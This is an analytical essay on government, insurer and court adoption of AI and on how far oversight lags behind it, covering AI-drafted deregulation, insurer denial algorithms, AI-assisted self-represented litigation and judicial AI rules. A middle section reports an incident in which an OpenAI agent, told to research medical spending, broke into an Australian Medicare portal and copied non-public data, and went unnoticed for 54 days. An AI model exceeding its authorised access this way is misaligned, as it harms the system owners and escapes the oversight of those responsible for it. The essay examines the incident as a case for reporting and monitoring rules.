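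*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) gives an example of how long changing a rule can take. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) took three years to change one number, its limit on fine particles in the air. It had to process 700,000 comments, and it published a 200-page preamble to explain the result.

The mandatory waits account for little of that. The public had 60 days to comment, and the rule took effect about 60 days after publication, for a total of about four months. Gemini could have drafted the preamble quickly too, but the EPA still had to decide where to set the limit and prepare to defend it in court. The particle standard therefore supports the claim that drafting is rarely the bottleneck. It is much weaker evidence that the law slows governments, since the law would have allowed the EPA to finish far sooner.

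Suppose an agency uses AI to draft a major rule in 30 days and answer comments in another 30. If the White House takes the full 90 days for each of its two reviews, and the comment period and the wait before the rule takes effect last 60 days each, the process takes 360 days, about a third of the time the EPA needed. If each review takes two weeks, the total falls to 208 days. The reviewers work for the president, so they have little reason to delay a rule he wants. Thirty days might be enough to draft the repeal of an obsolete reporting form, but it is implausibly short for judging the health effects of air pollution.

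Minimum times also don't limit how many rules an agency can work on at once. If it publishes 50 proposals on the same day, each with a 60-day comment period, the groups that want to object have to read all 50 in those 60 days. That may be far too little time, even if 60 days is plenty for one rule.

AI could probably save the most work at the comment stage. One person reading full-time, at a minute per comment, would need almost six years to get through 700,000 comments, though many comments in large campaigns are copies of each other. The Transportation Department already uses AI agents to sort comments, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses generative AI to judge whether each commenter supports a rule, according to a Bloomberg report excerpted in SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026). DOGE's estimate of the savings is not believable,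 because it assumes that people could process more than 100,000 comments in about 36 hours, or 1.3 seconds per comment. DOGE said SweetREX would cut this to 2.4 hours. A former Labor Department official told FedScoop that the work often took weeks, even on rules that the department wanted out quickly.

If opponents sue, a careless agency can lose all the time it saved by using AI. Ascher (2026), in *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans*, explains that courts can set aside a rule if the agency ignored an important part of the problem or gave reasons that contradict its own evidence. Ascher, a lawyer, also sees reasonable but untested arguments that officials who merely proofread a model's output have not done the reasoning the law requires. If courts agree, agencies cannot delegate that reasoning to a model. In a later essay, *Some First Principles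 on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026), he argues that agencies should generate only as much text as their staff can properly review. An agency content with "good enough" may ignore that advice, and it would still gain something if a bad rule stayed in force for a year before a judge canceled it.

### What the plans had produced by late 2026

Neither plan was publicly known to have produced a finished rule by late 2026. The Transportation Department had used AI to draft one Federal Aviation Administration rule, but the rule was still unpublished when ProPublica reported on the plan in January. Zerzan had called his department the "point of the spear" for the whole government. Two senior technology officials in the administration doubted this, and one called it "very much a marketing thing".

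DOGE fell far short of its target of eliminating 100,000 regulations. *Regulatory Reform Results for Fiscal Year 2025*, from OIRA, the White House office that reviews rules, counts 646 deregulatory actions across the government, of which 218 changed the Code of Federal Regulations. Each of those 218 would have had to remove about 460 regulations to meet the target. The comparison is rough because one action can repeal many provisions and the count stops before DOGE's January deadline. But Bloomberg Law's *Trump’s Actions to Slash Red Tape Fall Short of Early Promises* (2026) found that most of the final actions were relatively minor. By 18 March 2026, it had identified at least 17 that the government expected to affect the economy by $100 million or more.

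It is hard to tell how much AI contributed to any of this. WIRED reports that no American law requires the government to disclose whether it used AI to write a rule. When the legal group Democracy Forward asked HUD for its records, the department withheld more than 100 documents. According to the Freedom of the Press Foundation, the department claimed that the privilege for internal deliberations covers AI prompts and "deliberative AI input". Some of what looks like slow adoption may therefore be undisclosed AI use. The effort also continues. Scott Langmack, who worked on the DOGE team at HUD, now describes himself as executive director of "deregulation AI" at the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office.

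### Counting uses of AI

Every year OMB publishes an inventory of the ways in which federal agencies use AI. The totals have grown quickly.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reported uses | 710 | About 2,130 | 3,611 |
| Uses that agencies labelled as higher-risk | No comparable figure | 351 | 445 |

The 2025 total is 69 percent above the 2024 total. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives a rise of 105 percent because it uses a lower 2024 count of 1,757. The two higher-risk figures aren't strictly comparable because the test was narrower in 2025. Agencies flagged systems in 2024 if they controlled or significantly influenced outcomes affecting people's rights or safety, but in 2025 they flagged "high-impact" systems, which serve as the principal basis for decisions affecting rights or safety.

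Many of the 3,611 uses aren't yet affecting anyone. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* lists 1,040, or about 29 percent, as in operation, 1,479 as not deployed, 440 as pilots and 314 as retired. That fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account fairly well, since trying out a tool is much easier than changing how an office works.

Part of the growth also comes from how agencies report AI use rather than from greater use. NASA's entries jumped from 18 to 425, but the agency told FedScoop (*Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*) that it had mainly started listing research projects it used to leave out. Without NASA, the government-wide increase falls from 69 percent to about 51 percent. Some offices listed ordinary statistical software as AI, and others listed the same tool several times.

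The omissions matter more. The Defense Department and parts of the intelligence community are exempt, and HUD's list omits SweetREX. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) also does not require agencies to describe each use of commercial software separately unless that use is high-impact. A chatbot used by 10,000 employees might therefore add less to the total than a few laboratory experiments.

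Even a perfect count of AI uses would be a poor measure of speed, because it treats all uses alike. The Administration for Children and Families, part of the health department, reported two tools for finding grants and job descriptions that conflict with the president's orders on diversity. Those two could change more decisions in a month than hundreds of NASA research projects. To show whether AI speeds up government, OMB would need to publish how long each decision took, from first draft to final action, and whether officials used AI.

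In the UK, more than 20,000 civil servants used generative AI for three months and saved an average of 26 minutes a day, according to a blog post by Duggal (2026). That is about 6 percent of a working day. If staff time alone had determined how long the particle standard took, that saving would have shortened the three years by about two months. A system built to draft rules could save more, since the average covers many kinds of work done with general-purpose tools, but 6 percent is far below the 80 to 90 percent that the Transportation Department's staff heard about.

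### Where the reply is weak

Inertia also slows overseers, because courts and audit offices have their own budget cycles and cautious staff. If a ministry takes five years to adopt AI and its auditor takes ten, the auditor spends five years checking AI-assisted work with its old methods. Inertia protects oversight only while it slows governments at least as much as the bodies that check them.

Leaders can also choose routes with fewer steps. Of the 646 deregulatory actions, 428 changed guidance, policies and similar documents rather than the Code of Federal Regulations, and agencies can usually revise such documents without asking for public comments. Agencies may also skip comments on a formal rule if they have "good cause", and in April 2025 President Trump told them to use this exception to repeal rules that were plainly unlawful. SweetREX could prepare *direct final rules*, which take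 effect on a set date unless the agency receives significant objections. Drafting takes up a larger share of the total time on all these routes, so AI makes more difference.

Buying software may also be getting easier. The Center for Progressive Reform argues that federal purchasing rules now favour quick commercial deals, often without a thorough check of the product's transparency. An OMB official said that in 2025 more than three-quarters of the largest agencies had given at least 10,000 employees access to a major chatbot, according to FedScoop. Access to a chatbot doesn't by itself change how an agency makes decisions, but officials who already have one can use it without waiting for a procurement.

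Staff cuts both encourage and hinder AI adoption. The Transportation Department lost almost 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, including more than 100 lawyers, in the first year of President Trump's second term, according to ProPublica. An agency with ambitious plans and fewer people has an obvious reason to use a model for writing, but it also has fewer people to catch the model's mistakes. Brookings points out that many of the government's AI specialists were recent hires, who are the easiest to dismiss. Losing them probably slowed the more difficult projects but did little to stop officials from pasting documents into chatbots.

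The evidence of slow adoption also comes mainly from civilian agencies, while the most serious worries are about military and intelligence uses. Public comment periods don't delay military operations or intelligence searches, and the official inventory omits most of these uses. Brookings mentions a *Wall Street Journal* report that the Defense Department used Claude to help with the attack on Venezuela in which American forces captured Nicolás Maduro. If the report is right, the military was using a leading commercial model in a major operation while most civilian projects were still pilots or plans.

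### Refutation or delay

The argument that institutional inertia slows governments' use of AI has held up well so far for ordinary civilian rulemaking. Officials promised drafts in minutes and the repeal of 100,000 regulations, but little of that had visibly happened by late 2026. The evidence doesn't show that AI has already made American agencies regulate several times faster.

Whether adoption stays slow depends on what is delaying it. Agencies can eventually solve budget, training and security-approval problems, and the White House is pressing them to do so. *AI as Normal Technology* forecasts slow change rather than none. One critical response, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI like earlier technologies. A few years of slow adoption are compatible with both views, so the American record doesn't yet show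 which is right.

Comment periods and the duty to give reasons are different, because they will still take time even when every official has an excellent AI model. They can slow actors for as long as legislators keep them and courts enforce them. Inertia therefore seems to delay the oversight lag without refuting the argument that it will occur, and the delay is likely to be shortest for decisions that a leader can make by memo or in secret.

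## Filing counts and incident reports: companies, litigants and the load on courts and regulators

American health insurers are a good test of the oversight-lag argument as it applies to companies, because the law requires some of them to report how often they deny claims and how often patients object. An insurer can change how it handles claims without the comment periods that slow ministries down, and some insurers relied on software for this work years before ChatGPT existed.

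### How a prediction can end a patient's care

Insurers use software at several stages of a claim. A lawsuit against Cigna alleges that a system called PxDx let doctors deny claims in large batches without reviewing each one, according to DistilINFO. UnitedHealth's nH Predict estimates how long a patient will need to stay in a nursing facility after leaving hospital. Employees called care coordinators use the estimate, and when the insurer decides to stop paying, it notifies the patient that coverage will end.

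The dispute is over how much the estimate influences that decision. InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* recounts a report by the news outlet STAT that managers had set staff a goal of keeping stays within 1 percent of the predicted number of days. For a predicted stay of 20 days, that is a margin of about five hours. The company told Becker's (*Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*) that it uses the tool only as a guide and bases coverage decisions on Medicare's criteria and the patient's plan.

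A Senate investigation found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using the company naviHealth and its nH Predict software in 2019. This suggests the software increased denials, but naviHealth also brought new staff and procedures, which may account for some of the rise.

### Denials and appeals

National figures compiled by the health research group KFF show no comparable jump. One set covers requests for approval before treatment under Medicare Advantage plans, which are private plans for people in Medicare, the federal programme mainly for older Americans. These figures come from *MA insurers made 53 million prior authorization determinations in 2024* (2026), a summary by the American Hospital Association. The other set covers claims after treatment under plans that people buy on HealthCare.gov, the federal insurance marketplace,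 and comes from KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026).

| 2024 | Medicare Advantage, before treatment | HealthCare.gov plans, after treatment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decisions | Nearly 53 million | 451 million (in-network) |
| Denied | 4.1 million (7.7%) | About 85 million (19%) |
| Share of denials that patients or doctors appealed | 11.5% | Under 1% |
| Share of appeals that overturned the denial, at least partly | 80.7% | About 34% |

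The HealthCare.gov denial rate was about the same as in 2023. The Medicare Advantage rate fell from 7.4 percent in 2022 to 6.4 percent in 2023, according to AHA's *MA insurers made nearly 50 million prior authorization determinations in 2023* (2025), and then rose to 7.7 percent. These averages don't yet show that insurers' growing use of AI is making them refuse more care overall, but an average can hide a large change at one company or for one kind of treatment.

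The appeal figures are more worrying. Medicare Advantage patients and their doctors appealed roughly 470,000 denials and won about 380,000 of those appeals. They left another 3.6 million denials unchallenged. People probably appeal the denials that look most clearly wrong, so appeals of the rest would succeed less often. But if only a quarter of the unchallenged denials were wrong, that would be about 900,000 uncorrected mistakes. The plaintiffs suing UnitedHealth allege that nH Predict has a "90% error rate". Because appealed denials are probably not a representative sample, even a 90 percent success rate on appeal would not show that 90 percent of all denials were wrong.

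Appeals are a fire alarm, in McCubbins and Schwartz's sense, that very few people set off. AI might change this, because a chatbot can turn a denial letter and a medical record into an appeal in a few minutes. KFF mentions new tools that help patients and doctors write appeals this way, but there seems to be no published count of AI-written appeals. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* reports that 7.5 percent of denials were appealed in 2019, 11.7 percent in 2023 and 11.5 percent in 2024. The share therefore did not surge in the first two full years after ChatGPT's release, though the tools have improved a great deal since.

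### Eight years to a possible trial

The families of former patients sued UnitedHealth on 14 November 2023, according to Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*. By then the company had been using nH Predict for more than four years. The judge dismissed several claims because federal law overrode them, but allowed the claim that UnitedHealth had broken its contracts, which said clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions.

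The parties have spent much of the time since then fighting over documents. UnitedHealth asked to limit the first stage of evidence-gathering to the named patients, and the court refused in September 2025. On 9 March 2026, almost 28 months after the suit began, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) required UnitedHealth to disclose how nH Predict works, what the company hoped to gain from it, and what its internal AI review board said about it. The company can withhold the source code, data and rules, so the plaintiffs may learn how employees used the predictions without being able to test whether the predictions were any good.

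The court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) sets a deadline of 31 December 2026 for requesting class-action status and an approximate trial-ready date of 6 December 2027, more than eight years after UnitedHealth began using the software. A patient whose coverage ended in 2019 had to pay for care or go without it long before then.

Some states have tried to add a check before care is denied. Since January 2025, California has required a licensed health professional to make any decision to refuse care as medically unnecessary. KFF describes other state laws that let regulators audit the data behind an AI system or that require developers to test it and disclose the results. The Trump administration holds that state AI laws should not apply, and Congress has not passed its own law on the subject.

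A rule that a human must decide is easy to satisfy on paper. UnitedHealth already says that humans make its coverage decisions. If STAT's account is right, managers judged those humans by how closely they followed the prediction, so a regulator would have to check staff targets as well as who signed the form. The rule also affects few of the denials in KFF's data, since medical necessity made up only 5 percent of the reasons HealthCare.gov insurers gave for refusing in-network claims. Missing paperwork and other administrative faults made up 25 percent, and "other" made up 36 percent.

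### More people in court without a lawyer

The best counts of AI's effect on legal work concern ordinary people rather than companies. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, studied more than 4.5 million civil cases in US federal courts, excluding those brought by prisoners. The share of cases involving someone without a lawyer was about 11 percent for almost two decades, then began to rise.

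| | Average before ChatGPT | Latest figure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cases a year with a self-represented party | 23,210 | 41,490 (year to September 2025) |
| Share of all cases | About 11% | 16.8% |
| Docket entries in the first 180 days, per self-represented case | 16.9 | 23.3 |
| Docket entries in the first 180 days, per case with lawyers | 18.2 | 22.5 |
| Self-represented cases finished within 180 days, per quarter | About 2,000 | More than 4,000 |

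By spring 2025, self-represented cases were generating 158 percent more docket entries (motions, replies, orders and other events the court records) per court than before, because there were more cases and each involved more filings. The growth has continued, and people without lawyers had filed another 29,323 suits in 2026 by May, according to eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026).

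Nearly all of the increase comes from plaintiffs. The number who represented themselves roughly doubled, while the number of self-represented defendants fell slightly.

Shah and Levy do not claim to have proved that AI caused the rise, since everyone got access to chatbots at the same time. Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026) used prisoners as a comparison group in *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*, presumably because few prisoners can use a chatbot. Anything that affected a whole court district, such as a new filing fee, should have affected both prisoners and non-prisoners. Between 2022 and 2025, self-representation rose by 6.6 percentage points more among non-prisoners than among prisoners, or 5.7 points after adjusting for earlier trends. About 90 percent of prisoners already represented themselves, so that share had little room to grow, which makes the comparison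 imperfect. The researchers work for an AI company, though this part of their study relies on official court statistics.

The kinds of case that grew also suggest that AI played a part. In civil rights suits, where the plaintiff has to write a persuasive account of what happened, the share of plaintiffs without lawyers rose from 26 percent to 38 percent. That share barely changed in patent and other intellectual property cases. Small-claims filings in California, which require only a one-page form, did not rise.

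AI-written text is less common than these patterns might suggest. In *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson (2026) looked for signs of AI drafting in civil rights complaints and suits under various federal statutes. After correcting for false positives, 13.9 percent of the complaints written freely rather than on a court form showed such signs. Across all civil cases, plaintiffs without lawyers filed about 55 percent more suits per quarter than before ChatGPT, so roughly 35 percent of their recent suits were in excess of the earlier level. The samples differ, but detected AI drafting could explain less than half of the growth even if none of the flagged suits would have been filed otherwise. Some people probably asked a chatbot whether they had a case and then wrote the complaint themselves, and others may have sued for reasons unrelated to AI.

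### Who adds to the load, and who pays for it

Companies are often the defendants. Strom (2026) reports in *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* that a law firm that defends employers found that employment suits by people without lawyers grew by 49 percent in a year. Baker Donelson, another defence firm, tells employers in *The Rise of AI Assisted Pro Se Employment Litigation* that they still win overwhelmingly but that these cases now cost more to defend.

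Lawsuits are one of the main checks on companies, and AI is helping ordinary people start more of them, which complicates the simplest version of the oversight-lag argument. Cohen-Sasson examined complaints with signs of AI drafting, and most came from people who had not appeared in the sample before, so a few habitual litigants can't account for them.

But plaintiffs without lawyers lost 96 percent of the time between 1998 and 2017, according to ABA Journal's *With support from AI, more pro se cases hit court dockets*. Cohen-Sasson found that complaints with signs of AI drafting cited more law than others, yet judges dismissed 61.1 percent of them, compared with 53.6 percent of the rest. A company that expects to win can treat the extra suits as a routine expense. It may benefit if judges become impatient with all self-represented plaintiffs, including those with good cases.

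Courts have not visibly slowed down so far, though the backlog model might predict growing delays. The share of self-represented cases that ended within 180 days stayed in its normal range, so federal courts were closing about twice as many of them as before, at the same speed. The figures don't show whether judges became more efficient or gave each case less attention.

Federal figures leave out most American litigation, because state and local courts handle more than 90 percent of civil cases. Worledge and colleagues warn that debt buyers may use AI to file more claims in those courts. If they do, the extra load could come from powerful firms instead of ordinary people.

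Counts are much weaker for other kinds of AI-assisted filing. Lists of court decisions about invented citations include only the citations somebody noticed, so a rising total may reflect more careful checking as well as more errors. Agencies that count freedom-of-information requests or public comments don't generally record whether AI wrote them. Both powerful firms and individuals could flood a regulator even before ChatGPT. New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments on a 2017 plan to repeal internet regulations were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies produced about 8.5 million of the fake comments, and one college student submitted more than 7 million using simple software.

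### Why cheaper legal work may not end disputes sooner

In *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* (Lawfare, February 2026), Justin Curl, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan give a general reason to doubt that AI will speed up the law. They describe three bottlenecks between better AI and better results for clients. Rules against practising law without a licence may keep people from using AI for legal help. Human oversight of the work is slow and error-prone. And in an adversarial system, a litigant has to do better than an opponent who can also use AI.

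A standard economic model of contests illustrates the adversarial problem. Suppose two companies dispute $100,000, and each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total pages filed. If a page costs *c* dollars to produce, each side does best by filing 100,000 / (4*c*) pages. At $500 a page, each company files 50 pages and spends $25,000. If AI cuts the cost to $50 a page, each files 500 pages and still spends $25,000. Each side's chance of winning is still one half, but the judge has 1,000 pages to read instead of 100.

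Real judges don't reward length like this, and courts limit the number of pages in a brief. But the logic still applies to things courts limit less tightly, such as the number of motions or demands for documents. It also leaves out the benefit to a side that previously could not afford to argue at all. A tenant who files ten good pages against a landlord's 50 is better off than one who files nothing.

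The federal data fit the argument fairly well. Docket entries per case rose 38 percent for self-represented parties and 23 percent for cases with lawyers, but cases took about as long as before and ended in much the same ways. Shah and Levy warn of an arms race between private litigants if this continues. Clients of large law firms have not seen lower bills. Zhang and colleagues report that revenue at the 100 largest American firms grew 13 percent in 2025, while billable hours at 50 of them rose 0.1 percent.

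The effect on oversight depends on who gains from delay. When a patient sues an insurer that has already stopped paying, every extra round of motions helps the insurer. But when regulators must approve a product before it goes on sale, a longer argument mostly hurts the company.

### The Medicare portal: 83 days without a warning

The time a lawsuit takes to resolve a complaint doesn't include the time a company's conduct stayed hidden from everyone who might complain. An incident in Australia shows how long that can be. On 19 June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Parliament later received almost 100 pages of emails and texts about the government's response, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) used them to reconstruct the dates.

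| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal and copies public and non-public data | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff find the email in a daily check of the inbox | 84 |
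| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness in the portal | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |

OpenAI was using the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models, and had asked it to research medical spending. The company discovered the breach only when it reviewed "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It sent an email to an address meant for security tips from the public, saying it had found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or personal information.

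Australian law probably did not oblige OpenAI to disclose the incident. The country's main data-breach scheme requires organisations that hold personal information to report breaches likely to cause serious harm. It was not written for a company whose software breaks into someone else's system. The government's later interest in a new reporting duty suggests that it also saw a gap.

OpenAI apologised and set up an Australian task force, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026). On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it had ordered, but did not publish the findings. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes the recommendation that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". Another recommendation calls for options for a "failure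 to prevent" offence, which could matter because OpenAI says the breach was unintentional. The government also plans an AI safety regulator, according to The Queenslander's *AI safety watchdog to be set up after Medicare breach* (2026), and legislation in 2027. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the recommendations create no new duty and set no start date.

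A reporting deadline would have removed only part of the delay. If the law had given OpenAI 72 hours from 12 August, the government would have heard by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. The 54 days before that would have remained, because OpenAI could not report an incident it had not yet noticed. To shorten that period, a regulator would have to make companies monitor their agents while the agents are working.

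### AI or older gaps

Those 54 days are the clearest sign here of AI itself outpacing a check, because OpenAI ran so many agents that its own security team took that long to notice that one of them had hacked a foreign government. The other delays have more familiar causes. No rule required OpenAI to act quickly once it knew, and the agency had not fixed its weak portal. Australia's audit office had already found in 2024 that Services Australia's arrangements for managing cyber incidents were only "partly effective", according to Information Age's *Govt agencies unprepared for significant cyber incident*.

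Older gaps in oversight explain even more of the lag in American health insurance. UnitedHealth adopted the nH Predict algorithm three years before ChatGPT appeared. Federal officials have collected denial data from HealthCare.gov insurers since 2015, but KFF reports that they have not used it to oversee those insurers. The law also requires employers' health plans, which cover most Americans under 65, to disclose such data, but the government has never implemented that requirement. A regulator could use an ordinary spreadsheet to compare denial rates, which ranged from 3 to 36 percent among HealthCare.gov insurers in 2024.

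AI may still widen these gaps. An insurer can apply a new model to every claim at once, and a regulator that failed to investigate a 36 percent denial rate in a published table is unlikely to notice a subtler change inside the software. But most of the delay so far has occurred because legislators never wrote certain duties into law and regulators have not used some of their powers, so giving regulators better AI would not be enough to remove it.

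## Adoption data: how courts, legislatures and audit offices use or restrict AI

Courts, legislatures and audit offices all use AI, mostly to find, sort and summarise documents. It is harder to tell whether they are adopting it more slowly than the governments they check, because nearly every published figure measures something different. Courts have the most detailed rules on AI use and the best surveys of it.

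### What courts allow

At the national level, US federal courts have only advisory guidance on AI. In an October 2025 letter to the Senate, the Administrative Office of the United States Courts (2025) described interim guidance sent to all federal judges and their staff on 31 July. It lets them use and experiment with AI as long as they check everything it produces and stay accountable for the result. It advises against letting AI decide cases and recommends extreme caution when using it on new legal questions. Under the guidance, judges should consider whether to disclose their use of AI but don't have to, so the parties may never find out.

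The detailed rules are local. Each of the 94 federal districts is responsible for its own policy, according to a judge quoted in Law360's *As Judicial AI Use Gains Steam, Training Lags* (2026). California's Rule 10.430 covers the state's trial courts, appeal courts and supreme court, and leaves each court that permits generative AI to write its own policy (Morgan Lewis, *California Courts Adopt Rule Governing the State’s Generative AI Use*, 2025). New York's rules apply to court-owned devices and to court work on any other device, including a judge's personal phone (Bloomberg Law, *NY Court System Issues Rules for AI Use by Judges, Staff*, 2025).

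Other countries set different limits on AI use. England and Wales revises its guidance often. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025) replaced a version only six months old. The Canadian rule in the table comes from the Victorian Law Reform Commission's *International guidelines for court users, judicial officers and court staff*.

| Courts | Date of rules | Allowed | Forbidden or discouraged |
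| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US federal courts | July 2025 | Use and experiments, if a person checks the output | Leaving a decision to AI |
| England and Wales | October 2025 (latest version) | Summaries and administrative work | Putting private information into public tools; relying on AI for legal research |
| Canada | 2024 | Support for a judge's work | Delegating a judge's authority to decide |
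| Brazil | March 2025 | Drafting, if a person reviews the text | Decisions without human oversight |
| Kerala, India (district courts) | July 2025 | Approved tools, for example for translation | Using AI to reach findings, orders or judgments |

The Kerala High Court's ban on using AI to decide cases, a task judges cannot delegate, is among the strictest. But the court also told trial courts to use an AI tool from November 2025 to transcribe witness testimony, which is slow clerical work.

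Brazil's courts have roughly 80 million cases pending, which gives them a strong reason to adopt AI quickly. In December 2024 the Supreme Federal Court introduced MARIA, a generative system that helps write case reports and summaries of rulings. The National Council of Justice, which supervises the courts, then issued rules allowing judges to draft with such tools while remaining fully responsible for their decisions.

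The European Union's AI Act regulates the software that judges use more than the judges themselves. It classifies software as high-risk if it helps judges research the facts and the law or apply the law to a case. Suppliers of this software must meet requirements for data quality, documentation and human oversight. Purely administrative software, such as a program that removes names from published judgments, is exempt. The requirements were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027. The delay also covers systems that ministries use to decide who gets public benefits, so it does not obviously favour either the governments that use AI or the bodies that check them.

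### How many judges use it

The best figures on use come from a December 2025 survey of American federal judges. Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, emailed a random sample of 502 of the 1,738 judges in the courts they studied, and 112 replied. Of those, about 62 percent had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, but only 22 percent used one daily or weekly.

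LawNext's *Survey Finds Majority of Federal Judges Have Used AI in Their Work* (2026) reports that 30 percent of the judges used AI for legal research and about 16 percent for reviewing documents. Only 1.8 percent, or about two judges, used it to draft orders, opinions or other documents they file in a case. The same share said they used it to "make decisions", which the federal guidance cautions against.

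Even the reported rate of use depends on the question. In the survey, 38 percent of judges said they had never used any of the listed tools at work, but 51 percent said they did not use AI in their work when asked what they used it for. Some judges may have forgotten a tool they tried once, or may not think of Westlaw, a long-established legal research service that now has AI features, as AI.

The low response rate leaves more room for error. If none of the 390 judges who did not reply used AI, 14 percent of the sample would be users, and if all of them did, 91 percent would be. Neither extreme is likely, but judges with strong views on AI may have been more willing to answer.

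District judges, who hear most lawsuits against the federal government, used AI less often than the other trial-level judges. About 14 percent used it daily or weekly, compared with 32 percent of bankruptcy judges. That 14 percent is only six people, so the gap may partly be chance. If the gap is real, AI is speeding up bankruptcy cases more than the cases that matter most for checking the executive.

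Judges' staff may use AI more than the judges know. One judge wrote that they were not certain whether their staff used any. Another said a law clerk had finished a memo and then, out of curiosity, asked an AI tool to write one on the same question, and 10 of the 11 cases it cited were fake. A third of judges permit AI in their chambers, 38 percent prohibit or discourage it, and 24 percent have no official policy. Nearly half said the court administration had offered them no training. About three-quarters of those who remembered an offer had attended.

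Some judges are trying more ambitious uses. Bloomberg Law's *Courts Explore More AI Use as Lawyers Take the Lead, Judges Say* (2026) reports that they have used AI to draft jury instructions, procedural histories and questions for hearings. Magistrate Judge Anthony Porcelli of Florida used a tool during a hearing to research a point that had just come up. If that means a judge doesn't need another round of written arguments, AI could shorten a case by weeks even though the hearing takes as long as before.

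### Two orders withdrawn in July 2025

On 20 July 2025 Judge Henry Wingate temporarily blocked a Mississippi law against diversity programmes in public schools. His order named parties who were not in the case, misquoted the law and referred to four people who did not appear in the record. After the state's lawyers pointed out the errors, Wingate replaced the order with a backdated "corrected" version, removed the original from the public docket and called the mistakes "clerical", according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges’ Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings*.

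Three days after Wingate's order, Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey withdrew a decision in a case about a drug company's shares. The decision contained invented quotations and reported that courts had refused to dismiss earlier cases that they had in fact dismissed. Again, lawyers for one of the parties found the mistakes.

The judges took longer to explain the errors. Senator Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Judiciary Committee, wrote to both judges on 6 October and released their replies on 23 October, 95 days after Wingate's order. Wingate's law clerk had used the AI search tool Perplexity, according to the ABA Journal's *2 federal judges reveal AI use by staff members*. Neals blamed a law student working in his chambers. According to Reuters' *Two federal judges say use of AI led to errors* (2025), both judges said the drafts had not gone through their chambers' usual review.

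Mississippi's government, whose law Wingate had blocked, caught its overseer's mistake. Court orders are easier to correct than most official decisions because lawyers on both sides read them closely and the loser has a strong reason to report an error. A family that receives a mistaken benefits letter, for example, seldom has a lawyer to read it.

According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use*, Judge Wingate now requires a second independent review of every draft, with printed copies of all cited cases attached. Judge Neals banned his clerks and interns from drafting with AI and added several levels of review. These remedies may make both courtrooms slower than they were before anyone there used AI. Bloomberg Law's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025) reports that other judges and law professors thought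 a ban was the wrong response and argued that courts would gain more by embracing the technology.

Two bad orders do not show how often AI introduces mistakes into rulings. The Administrative Office says it knows of cases where judges acted on questionable AI use in lawyers' filings, but it does not track them nationally.

### Why courts hold back

Confidentiality is the simplest reason for restricting AI. Case files contain children's names, medical records and trade secrets, and a judge who pastes a file into a public chatbot may be giving it to the company that runs the chatbot. English judges are supposed to report such a disclosure as a data incident. Ministries also hold secrets and face the same problem, most of which a private system with proper security could solve.

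Errors matter more in courts than in many other offices because later courts may rely on what a judge writes. Jaitley and colleagues spoke to one judge who said they would seriously consider resigning if they had published an opinion with invented citations. Better models and citation checks should weaken this reason for caution about AI over time.

Judicial independence is a more lasting concern. Courts hear cases against the government and against AI companies, so a tool that a ministry chose, or that a frequent defendant built, could give one side some influence over how judges read the law. In their essay on Schneier on Security, Schneier and Sanders are comfortable with individual judges choosing their own models but worry about one large company's product spreading through the whole judiciary. Letting thousands of judges pick their own tools would avoid that dependence on one company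 but make the tools harder to test.

Judges also have a duty to decide cases personally. The law gives a particular person the power to decide, and the losing party is entitled to that person's judgment even if a model would have reached a better one. Canada's guidelines treat this duty as absolute. The duty would remain even if courts dropped all their other restrictions on AI.

### The stalled evidence rules

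Courts have been slower still to write rules for the AI that other people bring into court. Suppose a police officer runs a photograph through a facial recognition program and testifies that it matched the defendant, but doesn't know how the program works. If an expert gave the same opinion, Rule of Evidence 702 would require the judge to decide first whether the expert's methods were reliable. It isn't clear that this test applies to the officer, and the defence can't cross-examine the program.

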